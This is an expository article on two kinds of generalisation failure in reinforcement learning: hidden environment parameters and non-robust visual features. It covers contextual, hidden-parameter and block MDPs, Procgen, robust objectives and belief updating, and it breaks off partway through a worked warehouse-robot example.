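# Unobserved environment parameters and feature robustness: two problems of generalisation in reinforcement learning

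## Two ways an agent can fail in a new environment

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn reward. The agent usually learns in one set of environments, such as a physics simulator or a collection of game levels. Its developers then want it to work in other environments, where it often does much worse. Researchers call this the problem of generalisation, and it has at least two causes.

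A walking robot trained in simulation is now on a real floor. Its sensors measure joint angles and speeds but not friction, so the same readings could come from dry concrete, where a long stride is safe, or from wet tile, where a long stride ends in a fall. Better processing of the readings will not help, because they do not contain the friction. The robot can either take a step that is tolerable on both floors, or take a short step, measure how far its foot slides and choose the next step accordingly.

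An agent that plays a platform game from pixels can also fail in a level that has the same rules as its training levels but unfamiliar art. Every platform and enemy is visible, and the right moment to jump is the same as before. The agent may still miss it because its neural network came to rely on some part of the picture that happened to accompany progress during training. *Local Feature Swapping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Bertoin and Rachelson, 2022) cites an example from platform games such as *Sonic*. Song and colleagues used saliency maps, which mark the pixels that most influence a network's choice, and found that agents relied on scenery that correlated with progress in training but misled them later.

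Igl, Ciosek and colleagues (2019) named the two problems in *Generalization in Reinforcement Learning with Selective Noise Injection and Information Bottleneck*. The robot needs "robustness to uncertainty", and the game agent needs "feature robustness".

### Decision processes and contexts

The standard model of an agent's task is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, a reward function $R$, a transition function $T(s' \mid s, a)$ that gives the probability of each next state, and a distribution $p(s_0)$ over starting states. "Markov" means that the current state and action settle the probabilities of what comes next, so that earlier history adds nothing. A policy $\pi$ is a rule that assigns probabilities to actions. The return is the total reward over an episode, which is one run of the task from start to finish. Many authors shrink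 later rewards by a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, so that the expected return is

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^t r_t\right],$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$. Training aims at the policy with the highest expected return. In an ordinary MDP a memoryless policy, one that depends on the current state alone, can do as well as any other.

That changes when the agent cannot observe part of the state. A partially observable MDP, or POMDP, adds a set of observations $O$ and an observation function $\phi$, and the agent receives $\phi(s)$ instead of $s$. *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Under Partial Observability* (Jeen, Bewley and Cullen, 2025) lists the usual reasons: sensors are noisy, objects block the view, or the observation leaves out a change in the environment's task or dynamics. The robot's floor is an example of the last. Earlier observations can carry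 information about the missing part, so an adaptive policy, which uses the history of the episode, may outperform every memoryless one.

Both models describe a single environment, whereas generalisation concerns a family of them. In *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021) model such a family as a contextual MDP. A context $c$ is whatever stays fixed during an episode but varies between episodes, such as a friction value, a level layout or a colour scheme. The full state is a pair $(s, c)$ of an underlying state and a context. At the start of each episode, a context is drawn from a distribution $p(c)$, and then a starting state is drawn from $p(s \mid c)$. The transition function then gives probability zero to any change of context.

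The context can affect four parts of the problem: the starting state, the dynamics, the reward and the observation function. Only the set of actions is the same in every context. In Kirk and colleagues' example of a self-driving car, all four parts vary. The city determines where the car may start, the road surface changes how it responds to the brakes, the destination sets the reward, and weather and time of day alter what the cameras record.

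The definition doesn't specify whether the agent observes the context. If the observation includes $c$, the agent can act on it directly. Otherwise, the family is a POMDP, even if each member is an MDP. For example, a robot that always walks on one floor faces an MDP, but if it could be on any of a hundred floors and has no friction sensor, it faces a POMDP. The context is often partly observable, as in Kirk and colleagues' example of medical treatment, where the patient is the context and the medical history reveals some of it.

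The survey compares its formalism with two older, narrower ones, which correspond to the two opening cases. Doshi-Velez and Konidaris proposed the first, the hidden-parameter MDP, in 2016. In it, an unobserved parameter controls the transition function, and later authors extended the idea to the reward. Here, "hidden parameters" means the part of the context that changes the dynamics or reward and that the current observation does not reveal. Song and colleagues studied families of environments in which the context changes only the observation function, so the underlying task stays the same while its appearance differs.

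### Training contexts, test contexts and the gap between them

To measure generalisation, an experimenter trains an agent on a set of contexts $C_{\text{train}}$ for a limited number of steps, then runs the resulting policy on a set of test contexts $C_{\text{test}}$ with no further training. Kirk and colleagues call this zero-shot policy transfer. The policy can still adapt within an episode, because their definition lets it depend on the whole history of that episode. The robot may test the floor with its first step and walk differently afterwards, but it may not carry what it found into another episode.

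The generalisation gap compares the two sets. If $J(\pi, C)$ is the expected return of a policy averaged over the contexts in $C$, then

$$\text{GenGap}(\pi) = J(\pi, C_{\text{train}}) - J(\pi, C_{\text{test}}).$$

An agent that averages 9 points on its training levels and 6 on new ones has a generalisation gap of 3 points. A policy that acts at random is likely to have a gap of about zero, since it is equally bad everywhere, and the gap also changes if the test levels happen to be easier or harder than the training levels. Kirk and colleagues therefore recommend test return as the main measure, with the gap beside it. The gap also does not identify a cause, because unknown friction and unfamiliar scenery can produce the same three-point loss.

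The distance between the training and test contexts also matters. *Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), a study of environments with adjustable dynamics, distinguishes interpolation, where test parameters resemble those in training, from extrapolation, where they do not. Jeen and colleagues tested both cases with simulated walking bodies. They trained agents on data from bodies whose mass and damping were 0.5 or 1.5 times the usual values. They then tested the agents at the usual values (interpolation) and at twice those values (extrapolation), without telling them of either change.

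### Procgen

Procgen, a suite of 16 simple video games, is a common benchmark for agents that act from images. Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues at OpenAI released it with *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019). A program generates each level from a random number, the level seed, which determines the layout, the artwork, and where and when objects appear. The agent receives a colour image of 64 by 64 pixels and chooses among 15 actions. In Kirk and colleagues' terms, each game is a contextual MDP and the seed is the context. Unfamiliar artwork is part of the design. According to *Measuring Sample Efficiency and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks* (2021), the generator selects the artwork and background in every game, though some games have more of both to choose from.

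The usual protocol trains an agent on a fixed set of 200 levels for 25 million steps and tests it on the full distribution of levels. These are the figures for the easy setting. Cobbe and colleagues' hard setting uses 500 levels and 200 million steps. AIcrowd, which hosted a competition on the benchmark, explained the choice of 200: in many of the games it produces a gap that is neither too large nor too small, which the organisers thought gave the best signal for measuring improvements in algorithms. Because the games score on different scales, Cobbe and colleagues rescale each return as

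$$R_{\text{norm}} = \frac{R - R_{\min}}{R_{\max} - R_{\min}},$$

with constants for each game that roughly bound the possible scores, and then average over the 16 games.

Cobbe and colleagues found that agents trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, overfitted strongly to small training sets in almost every game. Closing the gap between training and test performance took as many as 10,000 levels. In a separate experiment, they had agents play the levels in a fixed order, always starting from the first. The agents became competent on the early levels of most games, but switching to a random order showed that they had learned almost nothing about the levels in general.

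Procgen mostly tests for the game agent's problem rather than the robot's. Its designers intended the standard games to need very little memory, and they name visual generalisation as a main source of difficulty in all of them. Consistent with this, giving the network several recent frames instead of one barely changed performance.

Bertoin and Rachelson go further and argue that all levels of a game belong to one MDP rather than being separate environments. In their view, the rules are the same in every level, each level covers a different region of the state space, and each state has a single best distribution over actions. A policy that fails on a new level has therefore failed to generalise across states, much as an image classifier fails on new photographs. This is partly a matter of definition, since one can always include the context in the state. But the argument holds only if the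 screen shows everything that affects what happens next. Cobbe and colleagues mention a small exception in a footnote. In the game Chaser, the enemies make pseudorandom decisions that depend on the level seed, which the screen does not show.

### The distinction as Igl and colleagues drew it

Igl and colleagues drew their distinction in the related-work section of a paper on regularising agents that learn from images, which means discouraging their networks from fitting the training data too closely. They assume a distribution $q(m)$ over MDPs and look for the policy with the highest expected return under $q$. In one of their experiments, each episode uses a new MDP drawn from $q$, while in the other, on the game CoinRun, the agent trains on a fixed set of 500 levels.

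They define robustness to uncertainty as covering settings where "the unobserved MDP $m$ influences the transition dynamics or reward structure". The current state may then not contain enough information for the agent to act optimally in its actual MDP, so the agent must find the action that is optimal given the uncertainty about $m$. They say the problem arises mainly in robotics and control, where exact physical characteristics are often unknown.

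They list a few kinds of methods for it. Domain randomisation trains the agent across many random settings of a simulator, in the hope that reality will resemble one of them. Researchers can randomise the states or physical parameters such as friction coefficients and masses, and some let an adversary choose the disturbances instead of drawing them at random. Smaller or simpler networks have also helped, by making it harder to fit particular MDPs. Finally, the agent can learn an adaptive policy. One way is to treat the environment as a POMDP, which Igl and colleagues liken to Bayesian reinforcement learning. The agent maintains a belief (a probability distribution over the possible environments) and updates it as evidence arrives. Another way is meta-learning, which trains an agent on many tasks so that it adjusts quickly to the next.

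Feature robustness applies to environments with high-dimensional observations, such as images. In these environments, an agent can do better in states it has not seen before by learning better features, the internal quantities its network computes from the raw input. Igl and colleagues place their algorithm in this category, along with a group of benchmarks that mostly use procedurally generated levels. One of these benchmarks is CoinRun, which later became the first game in Procgen.

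The remedies for this kind of failure come largely from supervised learning, which fits a model to labelled examples, because the problem resembles the one that image classifiers face. More varied observations help, as do architectures with strong built-in assumptions, often about how the objects in a scene relate to one another. Established regularisation techniques have also worked, especially when there are few training environments. Igl and colleagues name weight decay, which penalises large network weights; dropout, which switches off random units during training; and batch normalisation, which rescales a network's internal signals.

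The two lists conflict on network size. Small networks helped in continuous control, while deeper ones did better on images. Cobbe and colleagues' later results on Procgen agree with the finding on images. Larger networks improved both learning speed and generalisation, and the smallest architecture they tried almost completely failed to train. That failure is weak evidence about generalisation, since a network that cannot master the training levels has little to carry over. The difference between continuous control and images may be partly due to the input, because a network that takes images has to do a lot of visual processing that isn't needed when the input is joint angles.

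Igl and colleagues wrote that the two types are not mutually exclusive, but that they believed them to be conceptually distinct and had found it useful to isolate them when studying methods. Robustness to uncertainty is defined by what information is missing, while feature robustness is defined by the kind of input the agent receives and whether its features carry over, so a problem can involve both. For example, a car that drives using camera images may reach a wet road at night, where the images are unlike its training data and the road's grip is unknown. Igl and colleagues also cite one work under both domain randomisation and feature robustness, in the latter case as a source of more diverse observations. *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (2021) later argued that a limited set of training environments can create hidden information even when each environment is fully visible.

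### Other meanings of "robustness"

Many authors use "robustness" for something stricter than either of Igl and colleagues' terms. In a robust MDP the designer specifies a set $\mathcal{P}$ of transition functions, any of which might be the true one, and looks for the policy that does best in the least favourable case:

$$\max_{\pi} \min_{P \in \mathcal{P}} J(\pi, P).$$

*Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) illustrates the objective with an agent that repeatedly leaves a starting state by one of two actions. One action leads to a good state, which gives a reward of 1, and the other to a bad state, which gives none; both states lead back to the start. The actions swap roles between two versions of the environment, and the agent does not know which version it is in. Among memoryless policies, the one with the best worst case chooses each action with equal probability every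 time, for a return of $\frac{1}{2}\gamma/(1-\gamma^2)$, or about 2.37 when $\gamma = 0.9$.

If one version is nine times as likely as the other, always taking the action that suits the likelier version yields 4.26 on average, far more than tossing the coin does, but it yields zero in the other version. A designer who maximises average return will prefer the fixed action, while one who maximises the worst case will prefer the coin. Grand-Clément's adaptive policy uses memory. It tosses the coin once, observes which state it reaches, and from then on repeats the action if that state was the good one and switches if it was not. Its return is $\gamma\left(\frac{1}{2} + \gamma^2/(1-\gamma^2)\right)$, about 4.29, in either version.

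Jeen and colleagues give the usual definitions for changes in dynamics. Generalisation is average performance on test parameters that differ from those in training, and robustness is worst-case performance on the set of parameters used in training. Bertoin and Rachelson likewise distinguish the max-min problem of robust MDPs from domain generalisation, which maximises an expectation over environments. *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty* (2026) also separates uncertainty about dynamics from perturbations of the agent's inputs. *Robust Successor Features* (2026) criticises the worst-case objective as overly pessimistic because it assumes an environment that works against the agent.

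Papers still use "robustness" and "generalisation" loosely. The "robustness test" in *Active Curriculum Refinement for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) runs a simulated two-legged walker over 128 terrains in each of six classes and reports the average return. Jeen and colleagues would count this as a test of generalisation.

Igl and colleagues also use their terms more broadly than the worst-case sense of robustness. Their stated objective is an average over $q(m)$, and their methods for robustness to uncertainty include both training against an adversary and optimising an average. Feature robustness need not involve any uncertainty about dynamics, since an agent can lack it in a game whose rules never change.

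## The formal difference: whether the current observation determines the best action

Igl and colleagues' two definitions overlap. We can sort contexts more cleanly by checking, separately for each part of a context, whether it changes the best action and whether the current observation reveals it.

Let $A^*(s,c)$ be the set of actions that are optimal in state $s$ for an agent that knows the context is $c$. A context is relevant if, in some state, no single action belongs to $A^*(s,c)$ for every $c$. *Contextualize Me* (2022) proves that if two contexts share no optimal action in some state, a policy that receives only $s$ is suboptimal in at least one of them, because it behaves the same way in both. It also proves that a policy can be optimal in both if it receives $c$ as well.

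When the agent receives only an observation $o = \phi(s,c)$, what matters is whether all the combinations of state and context that could have produced $o$ share an optimal action:

$$\bigcap_{(s,c)\,:\,\phi(s,c)=o} A^*(s,c) \neq \emptyset.$$

If this holds for every observation the agent may meet, some memoryless policy is optimal in every context, because the agent can always choose from the shared set. If it fails at an observation that the agent must meet in all the contexts concerned, no memoryless policy is optimal in all of them. If the agent can avoid the ambiguous observation in some of those contexts, a memoryless policy might still be optimal in every context, provided that the best behaviours in different contexts do not pass through the same ambiguous observation. *Contextualize Me* mentions this possibility but does not treat it as reliable.

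### The four combinations

| | The observation reveals the context | The observation does not reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| **The context changes the best action** | Feature problem: recognise a cue, such as a road sign | Uncertainty problem: act without knowing, for example, the friction |
| **The context does not change it** | Feature problem: ignore a distraction, such as background art | Harmless, such as the mass of the pole in cart-pole |

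*Contextual Intelligence* (Biedenkapp, 2026), a position paper on learning across contexts, gives a small example of a hidden and relevant context. The context and the action are each 0 or 1, and the reward is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. An agent that does not see the context cannot tell which action gives the reward. If both contexts are equally likely, every memoryless policy gets an average reward of one half, however long the agent trains. The same structure appears in medicine. *Robust Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Treatment Regimes under Model and Measurement Uncertainty* (2026) models adaptive therapy for metastatic prostate cancer as a contextual MDP whose hidden context differs between patients. The decision maker has to infer the context from the treatment history, so the optimal policy generally depends on that history.

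Backgrounds are the usual case of a visible but irrelevant context. Kirk and colleagues describe the Distracting Control Suite, a set of continuous-control tasks in which parameters change the colours of objects or move the camera. These changes alter the pixels a great deal without changing the right action, so the agent has to respond in the same way to very different inputs.

When a context is both visible and relevant, the agent has to act differently when that context changes. A driving agent must slow down when the number on a speed sign changes from 80 to 30, although only a few pixels differ. Multiroom, one of the two environments in which Igl and colleagues tested their agents, is another example. The agent crosses up to three rooms to reach a goal, and each episode has a new random layout. The observation includes the whole grid, so it always shows the position of the next door,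 which determines where the agent should go.

Both visible cases count as feature problems because the observation contains the necessary information and the agent processes it badly. But the agent needs features that ignore the visible change in one case and capture it in the other. A driving agent that learns to disregard colour will cope better with repainted cars and worse with traffic lights.

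A hidden parameter can affect predictions of what will happen without changing the best action. One example is cart-pole, a standard control task in which the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a hinged pole upright. Doshi-Velez and Konidaris (2013), in *Hidden Parameter Markov Decision Processes*, the preprint of their 2016 paper, varied the pole's mass and length and noted that the optimal policy stays the same, which is to move the cart left if the pole is falling to the left. The parameters did change the motion, and a model that inferred hidden parameters predicted the pole's angular velocity with about a sixth of the squared error of a model that pooled the data from all the poles.

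*Observations Meet Actions* (2025) similarly distinguishes how much information an agent needs to identify the context from how much it needs to act nearly optimally. The difference is information that is irrelevant to the decision. In cart-pole, an agent can act well without knowing the mass or the length, which it would have to find to identify the context.

Cart-pole therefore meets Igl and colleagues' definition of robustness to uncertainty, since an unobserved parameter influences the dynamics, but it does not pose the problem they describe. They allow for this by writing that the current state "might not" contain enough information to choose the best action. An unobserved parameter can also change the scores without changing the best action. If it halves every reward in some environments, returns there will fall even though no policy could have done better.

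The table classifies parts of a context, not whole environments, so one Procgen seed can fall into three cells. The layout is visible and relevant, the backdrop is visible and irrelevant, and in Chaser the seed also determines enemy decisions that the screen does not show.

### Hidden-parameter MDPs and block MDPs

Each of the two problems has a corresponding formal model. The model for unobserved parameters is the hidden-parameter MDP, a tuple $(S, A, \Theta, T, R, \gamma, P_\Theta)$. It adds to an ordinary MDP a set $\Theta$ of possible parameter values and a distribution $P_\Theta$ over them. For each new instance of the task, a value $\theta$ is drawn from $P_\Theta$, and the transition probabilities $T(s' \mid s, a, \theta)$ depend on it. In one of Doshi-Velez and Konidaris's examples, an agent swings a series of bats with different lengths and weights.

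The agent observes $s$ completely, but the same $s$ can occur under any $\theta$, so the agent cannot identify the parameter from a single observation. It can identify the parameter from a transition, because the same action from the same state leads to different next states with different bats.

This makes the family a POMDP, but an easier one than most, because $\theta$ stays fixed throughout an instance and old evidence about it remains valid. Doshi-Velez and Konidaris also assume that the agent knows when a new instance begins, as a batter knows when they pick up a new bat.

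The second test used the acrobot, a double pendulum that the agent must swing upright by applying torque at the middle joint. The hidden parameters matter here because a policy learned for one pair of segment masses generally does badly with another. The agent learned from data on eight pairs of masses and then faced 16 pairs. When it inferred the hidden parameters, it came close to optimal performance within 5 episodes, compared with 15 for an agent that started from an average model of all the data. Both agents kept updating their policies between episodes, so this was not a zero-shot test.

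The block MDP describes the opposite situation, in which the observation is complicated but leaves nothing out. Du, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2019), in *Provably efficient RL with Rich Observations via Latent State Decoding*, introduced it under that name. The environment has a finite set of latent states $S$ that the agent never sees directly. In state $s$ it emits an observation $x$, such as an image, with probability $q(x \mid s)$, and it moves between states with probability $p(s' \mid s, a)$. (Du and colleagues call $x$ a "context", which is a different use of the word from Kirk and colleagues'.)

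So far this could be a POMDP. The assumption that makes the difference is that each observation can come from only one latent state. One state may produce millions of images, but no image belongs to two states. The observations therefore fall into separate blocks $\mathcal{X}_s$, and there is a perfect decoder $f^*$ that maps each observation to its state. The transition probabilities between observations are then

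$$P(x' \mid x, a) = q\big(x' \mid f^*(x')\big)\; p\big(f^*(x') \mid f^*(x), a\big).$$

The first factor is the chance that the new state produces $x'$, and the second is the chance of moving from the state behind $x$ to the state behind $x'$. Neither depends on anything before $x$. The observations therefore form an MDP, and an agent can act optimally without memory by decoding the current image and taking the best action for that state. According to the survey *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a good decoder reduces the problem to one with only as many states as there are latent states. Some relaxed versions of the model let the blocks overlap, as long as the states remain statistically distinguishable.

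The agent must still learn the decoder. Du and colleagues showed that, under further assumptions, it can do so from a number of samples that does not depend explicitly on how many observations are possible. They assume that the true decoder is among the candidates the agent considers, and that different latent states tend to follow from different earlier states and actions. Their guarantee covers a single environment that always produces images in the same way, so it does not apply to a game whose artwork changes after training. In these terms, a feature failure occurs when the learned decoder agrees with $f^*$ on the training images but differs from it on new ones.

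The emission probabilities can also depend on a context $c$, as $q(x \mid s, c)$, an extension that Kirk and colleagues credit to Sodhani and colleagues. If $c$ is a background, the decoder should recover $s$ and discard $c$. If $c$ is a sign that the agent must obey, it becomes part of the latent state, and the decoder has to recover it too. Friction that does not affect the observation breaks the block assumption, because a grippy floor and a slippery floor produce the same $x$ and no decoder can tell them apart.

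The two models can also be combined. In *Learning Robust State Abstractions for Hidden-Parameter Block MDPs*, Zhang, Sodhani and colleagues (2020) argue that hidden-parameter MDPs assume too much about how well the agent observes the state, which limits their use with images. Their framework keeps the shared hidden structure and adds state abstractions inspired by block MDPs. The agent driving the car on a wet road at night needs both, because it must decode the lane's position from the picture and estimate the grip from how the car moves.

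### The principle of unchanged optimality

*The Principle of Unchanged Optimality in Reinforcement Learning Generalization* (Irpan and Song, 2019) proposes that benchmarks should be designed so that a single policy is optimal in all the training and test environments. The equivalent condition is easy to take for granted in supervised learning, where one function can be right on every example. A photograph of a cat still shows a cat after someone brightens or mirrors it, and no photograph has both "cat" and "dog" as its correct label. In reinforcement learning, there may be no single policy that is optimal in every environment.

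CoinRun's random textures satisfy the principle because a wall's texture does not affect when the agent should jump. Environments that differ only in the random seed for the starting state also satisfy it, since a policy that is optimal from every starting state is optimal for each seed. The principle also follows from Bertoin and Rachelson's view that all levels of a game form one MDP.

When physical parameters vary and the policy cannot observe them, the current observation may not determine the best action. Irpan and Song's example is MuJoCo, a physics simulator that researchers often use for robot control. An experimenter can change the gravity, the friction or the time between simulator steps, but in many MuJoCo tasks the observation lists only the positions and velocities of the joints. Gravity affects acceleration, which a velocity at a single moment does not show, so a memoryless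 policy cannot produce the right action for both low and high gravity. In *Recent RL Papers I've Worked On*, Irpan (2019) put the rule for changes in dynamics informally: "make this observable to your policy, or else your problem isn't well-founded."

For memoryless policies, the principle rules out only the hidden and relevant cell of the table. It applies to rewards as well as dynamics. If an agent must go to the red door in one episode and the blue door in the next, its designer has to indicate the goal. Kirk and colleagues give this requirement as one reason benchmarks with varying rewards take extra design work.

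Irpan and Song accept that a policy can still maximise average return when the principle fails, and that this may be enough for someone who wants a robust policy. Their theoretical objection is that the best policy for a sample of training environments need not match the policy the designer wants, so the benchmark becomes more like a test of memorisation. They call expecting good results in practice an empirical bet on regularities between the environments and on the limits of the optimiser. When the principle holds, a policy can still do well in training and badly in testing, but at least one policy does well in both.

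Useful results about hidden contexts can be proved, so the objection is too strong if it denies this. The prostate-cancer paper treats average performance over the patient population as the natural goal when a new patient arrives and no further training is possible, so the policy need not be optimal for every patient. It shows that a policy optimal on enough sampled contexts generalises to new ones from the same distribution, provided the distribution is broad enough to contain the contexts of interest.

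The principle is more useful for interpreting a score. If it holds, an agent that falls short of the optimum in each environment could in theory have learned to do better. Otherwise, some of the shortfall would remain even after perfect training.

Irpan and Song suggest two fixes. The designer can append $\theta$ to the state, which merges the whole family into one MDP, though they call this impractical. Or the policy can receive the history and infer $\theta$ from it. In some Atari games, the last four frames are enough.

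### A floor with unknown grip

Having the history is not always as good as seeing the context. For example, a robot walks for 10 steps on a floor that is either grippy or slippery, with equal chance, and the floor stays the same. At each step it goes fast or slow. Going fast gives a reward of $+1$ on a grippy floor and $-1$ on a slippery one, while going slow gives 0.2 on either. The robot sees its reward after each step, but a memoryless policy does not use past rewards.

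| Policy | Grippy | Slippery | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always fast | 10 | −10 | 0 |
| Always slow | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Fast once, then adapt | 10 | 0.8 | 5.4 |
| Knows the floor | 10 | 2 | 6 |

Without memory, the robot does best by always going slow. If it goes fast with probability $p$ at each step, its average reward per step is $p \cdot 0 + (1-p) \cdot 0.2$, which is highest when $p = 0$.

A robot with memory can go fast on the first step and look at the reward. If the reward is $+1$, it continues fast and earns 10 in total. If the reward is $-1$, it goes slow for the remaining nine steps and earns $-1 + 9 \times 0.2 = 0.8$. The average is 5.4, the highest that any policy can reach without knowing the floor in advance. Going slow reveals nothing about the floor, and each slow step before the first fast one lowers the average by 0.4.

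A robot told which floor it was on would average 6, which is 0.6 more than the adaptive robot. The difference comes from the slippery floor, where the test earns $-1$ instead of 0.2, a loss of 1.2 that occurs half the time. More training cannot recover it, because the robot has already learned exactly how both floors behave and what to do on each, but cannot tell which one it is on before its first step. The loss is the same for longer walks. Over 100 steps, the adaptive robot averages 59.4 and the informed one 60.

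Even a policy that adapts to its history cannot be optimal on both floors, because it has no history at the first step, when the best action on one floor is wrong on the other.

Memory also does not help a designer who cares only about the worst case. No policy can earn more than 2 on the slippery floor, and only a policy that never goes fast there earns 2, so always going slow still has the best worst-case return. In Grand-Clément's example, by contrast, testing the environment improved the worst case as well, because the test lost no return compared with the coin-tossing policy.

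Now suppose that grippy floors are matte, slippery floors are shiny, and the robot has a camera. If it reads the texture perfectly, a memoryless policy earns the full 6 by going fast on matte floors and slow on shiny ones. The physics and rewards are unchanged, but the task is now a block MDP with two latent states. Any shortfall from 6 now comes from how the robot processes the image, so better features could remove it. A robot that reads the texture imperfectly may still gain from testing the floor. The camera adds 4 points for a robot without memory but only 0.6 for one that adapts.

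### Contexts by origin and timescale

Biedenkapp instead classifies contexts by where they come from. Allogenic contexts come from the environment and do not depend on what the agent does. They include gravity, a robot's payload, the layout of a map and the lighting. Autogenic contexts arise from the agent's behaviour or internal state, such as its battery level, the wear on its motors or a goal set by its own planner.

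This classification does not line up with the one above. Gravity and lighting are both allogenic, but a walking robot usually has to infer gravity from its movements, whereas a camera records the effects of lighting directly. A designer therefore cannot determine whether an agent needs memory or better features just from knowing that a context is allogenic. Biedenkapp treats visibility separately, distinguishing context-oblivious policies, which receive only the state, from context-aware ones, which also receive the context or estimate it from history.

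The taxonomy adds a description of how contexts change over time. Kirk and colleagues define a context as fixed during an episode, but Biedenkapp argues that real contexts often change within one. Allogenic contexts tend to stay constant and then change abruptly, as when a robot steps off a paved path onto grass to let a pedestrian pass. Autogenic contexts change more smoothly, as when a battery runs down.

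Such changes widen the gap between an agent that has to infer the context and one that knows it. Suppose that the robot in the floor example crosses a visible boundary after five steps, and that the floor beyond it is equally likely to be grippy or slippery, whatever the first floor was. The old evidence is useless there, so the robot has to test again. It averages 2.4 on each half, or 4.8 in total, while a robot that always knew the floor would still average 6. If the boundary were invisible, the robot would also have to decide when its evidence was out of date. If the context is autogenic, the agent's test can alter what it is testing. For example, a robot that runs fast to measure its grip wears down its soles.

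Biedenkapp acknowledges in an appendix that the line between the two types depends on the point of view. For a learning agent, other agents that follow a fixed plan are allogenic context, while agents that react to the learner are autogenic. One could also avoid the new category by treating a battery level or a worn sole as part of the changing state, as an ordinary POMDP would.

Biedenkapp also wants context to cover more than physics, including an agent's role in a team, its resource budget and the law. A car that leaves Germany, where the Autobahn has no general speed limit, must obey a limit as soon as it crosses the border. The kind of problem it faces still depends on what it observes. If there is a legible sign at the border, the car has a feature problem, because it must recognise the sign. Without one, the road may look the same on either side, so the car has an uncertainty problem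 and must remember that it crossed.

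## Acting well when physical parameters are hidden

If an agent cannot observe a parameter that affects which action is best, its designer can train either a memoryless policy that does acceptably well across the likely values or an adaptive policy that learns about the value during the episode. Memoryless policies are simpler to train, and in some tasks they perform almost as well as adaptive ones. Either way, the designer must first decide how to weigh good results for some values against bad results for others.

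### Choosing one policy for all contexts

Let $\theta$ stand for the hidden parameters, such as masses and friction coefficients, and let $J(\pi, \theta)$ be the expected return of policy $\pi$ when the parameters equal $\theta$. Domain randomisation maximises the average,

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim p}\big[J(\pi, \theta)\big].$$

At the start of each training episode, the simulator draws $\theta$ from a distribution $p$ chosen by the designer. The learning algorithm needs no changes, which is much of the method's appeal. But the designer has to know which parameters vary in reality and by how much. *Observations Meet Actions* lists this as a drawback, along with the large amount of simulation the method often requires.

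A designer who fears the worst case maximises the minimum of $J(\pi, \theta)$ over a set of parameters, as in a robust MDP. One way to approximate this is adversarial training. A second learner chooses the parameters, or pushes the simulated robot, so as to lower the agent's return, and the two learners take turns improving. Another way is to estimate the transition probabilities $\bar{P}$ from data and guard against every alternative close to the estimate. *Robust Successor Features* gives a common form of such an "ambiguity set":

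$$\mathcal{T} = \big\{P : \|\bar{P}_{s,a} - P_{s,a}\|_\infty \le \kappa_{s,a} \text{ for every } s, a\big\}.$$

Here, $P_{s,a}$ is the distribution over next states after action $a$ in state $s$, and $\kappa_{s,a}$ limits how far any of its probabilities may differ from the estimate. Because the limit applies to each state and action separately, an algorithm can solve for the worst case one state at a time. This separation also adds to the pessimism, because the set can include a floor that is slippery under every stride the robot chooses and grippy under all the others, although no real floor is like this.

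Rajeswaran, Ghotra and colleagues (2016) proposed an intermediate objective in *EPOpt*, which averages over only the worst fraction $\alpha$ of contexts:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\big[J(\pi, \theta) \,\big|\, J(\pi, \theta) \le q_\alpha(\pi)\big],$$

where $q_\alpha(\pi)$ is the return that the policy fails to exceed in a fraction $\alpha$ of contexts. In finance, this quantity is called conditional value at risk. Setting $\alpha = 1$ gives the ordinary average, and as $\alpha$ approaches zero the objective approaches the worst case. In each round of training, the algorithm draws many sets of parameters, simulates an episode with each, and updates the policy using only the episodes with the lowest returns. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and 100 episodes, it learns from ten and discards the rest. Because it ranks single episodes, an unlucky run in an easy context can also end up among the ten.

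The three objectives can favour three different policies. Suppose a delivery robot carries one of ten equally likely loads, cannot weigh it, and can drive in one of three ways.

| Driving | Heaviest load | Second heaviest | Each of the other eight | Average | Worst case | Mean of worst 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | −10 | 4 | 10 | 7.4 | −10 | −3 |
| Moderate | 1 | 5 | 7 | 6.2 | 1 | 3 |
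| Slow | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Domain randomisation selects fast driving, the worst-case objective selects slow driving, and the EPOpt objective with $\alpha = 0.2$ selects moderate driving. Driving slowly scores 12 points higher than driving fast on the heaviest load but 5.4 points lower on average. The worst-case objective still selects slow driving because it leaves out the other nine loads. EPOpt's objective also leaves out most of the loads, but here it includes two instead of one, so it selects a less cautious speed.

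Caution is sensible if a tipped robot could injure someone and the reward does not reflect this. It helps less when no policy can succeed in one of the contexts. If the designer adds a load that the robot cannot move, every policy may get the same terrible return there, making it impossible to rank policies by their worst case. Their average returns can still be compared, because the load lowers every policy's average by the same amount. *Robust Successor Features* uses the average over the ambiguity set as its objective.

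None of these objectives requires a memoryless policy. An adaptive delivery robot could accelerate gently, observe how the load responds, and then choose a speed.

### Keeping a belief about the parameters

In principle, the ideal adaptive agent keeps a belief $b(\theta)$ about the hidden parameters, starting from the training distribution $p$. After it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and arrives in $s'$, it applies Bayes' rule:

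$$b'(\theta) = \frac{b(\theta)\, T(s' \mid s, a, \theta)}{\sum_{\theta'} b(\theta')\, T(s' \mid s, a, \theta')}.$$

The agent raises the probability of values of $\theta$ that made the observed result likely and lowers the probability of the others. If the reward also depends on $\theta$, the agent multiplies the probability of each value by how probable that value makes the reward it received.

For example, a warehouse robot finds a box that is equally likely to be light or heavy. The reward is 1 for lifting a light box, $-2$ for trying to lift a heavy one, and 0 for leaving the box. Lifting it straight away would give an average reward of $-0.5$, so the robot should leave it. But suppose the robot can push the box once before deciding, for a reward of $-0.05$, and that a push moves a light box with probability 0.8 and a heavy one with probability 0.3.

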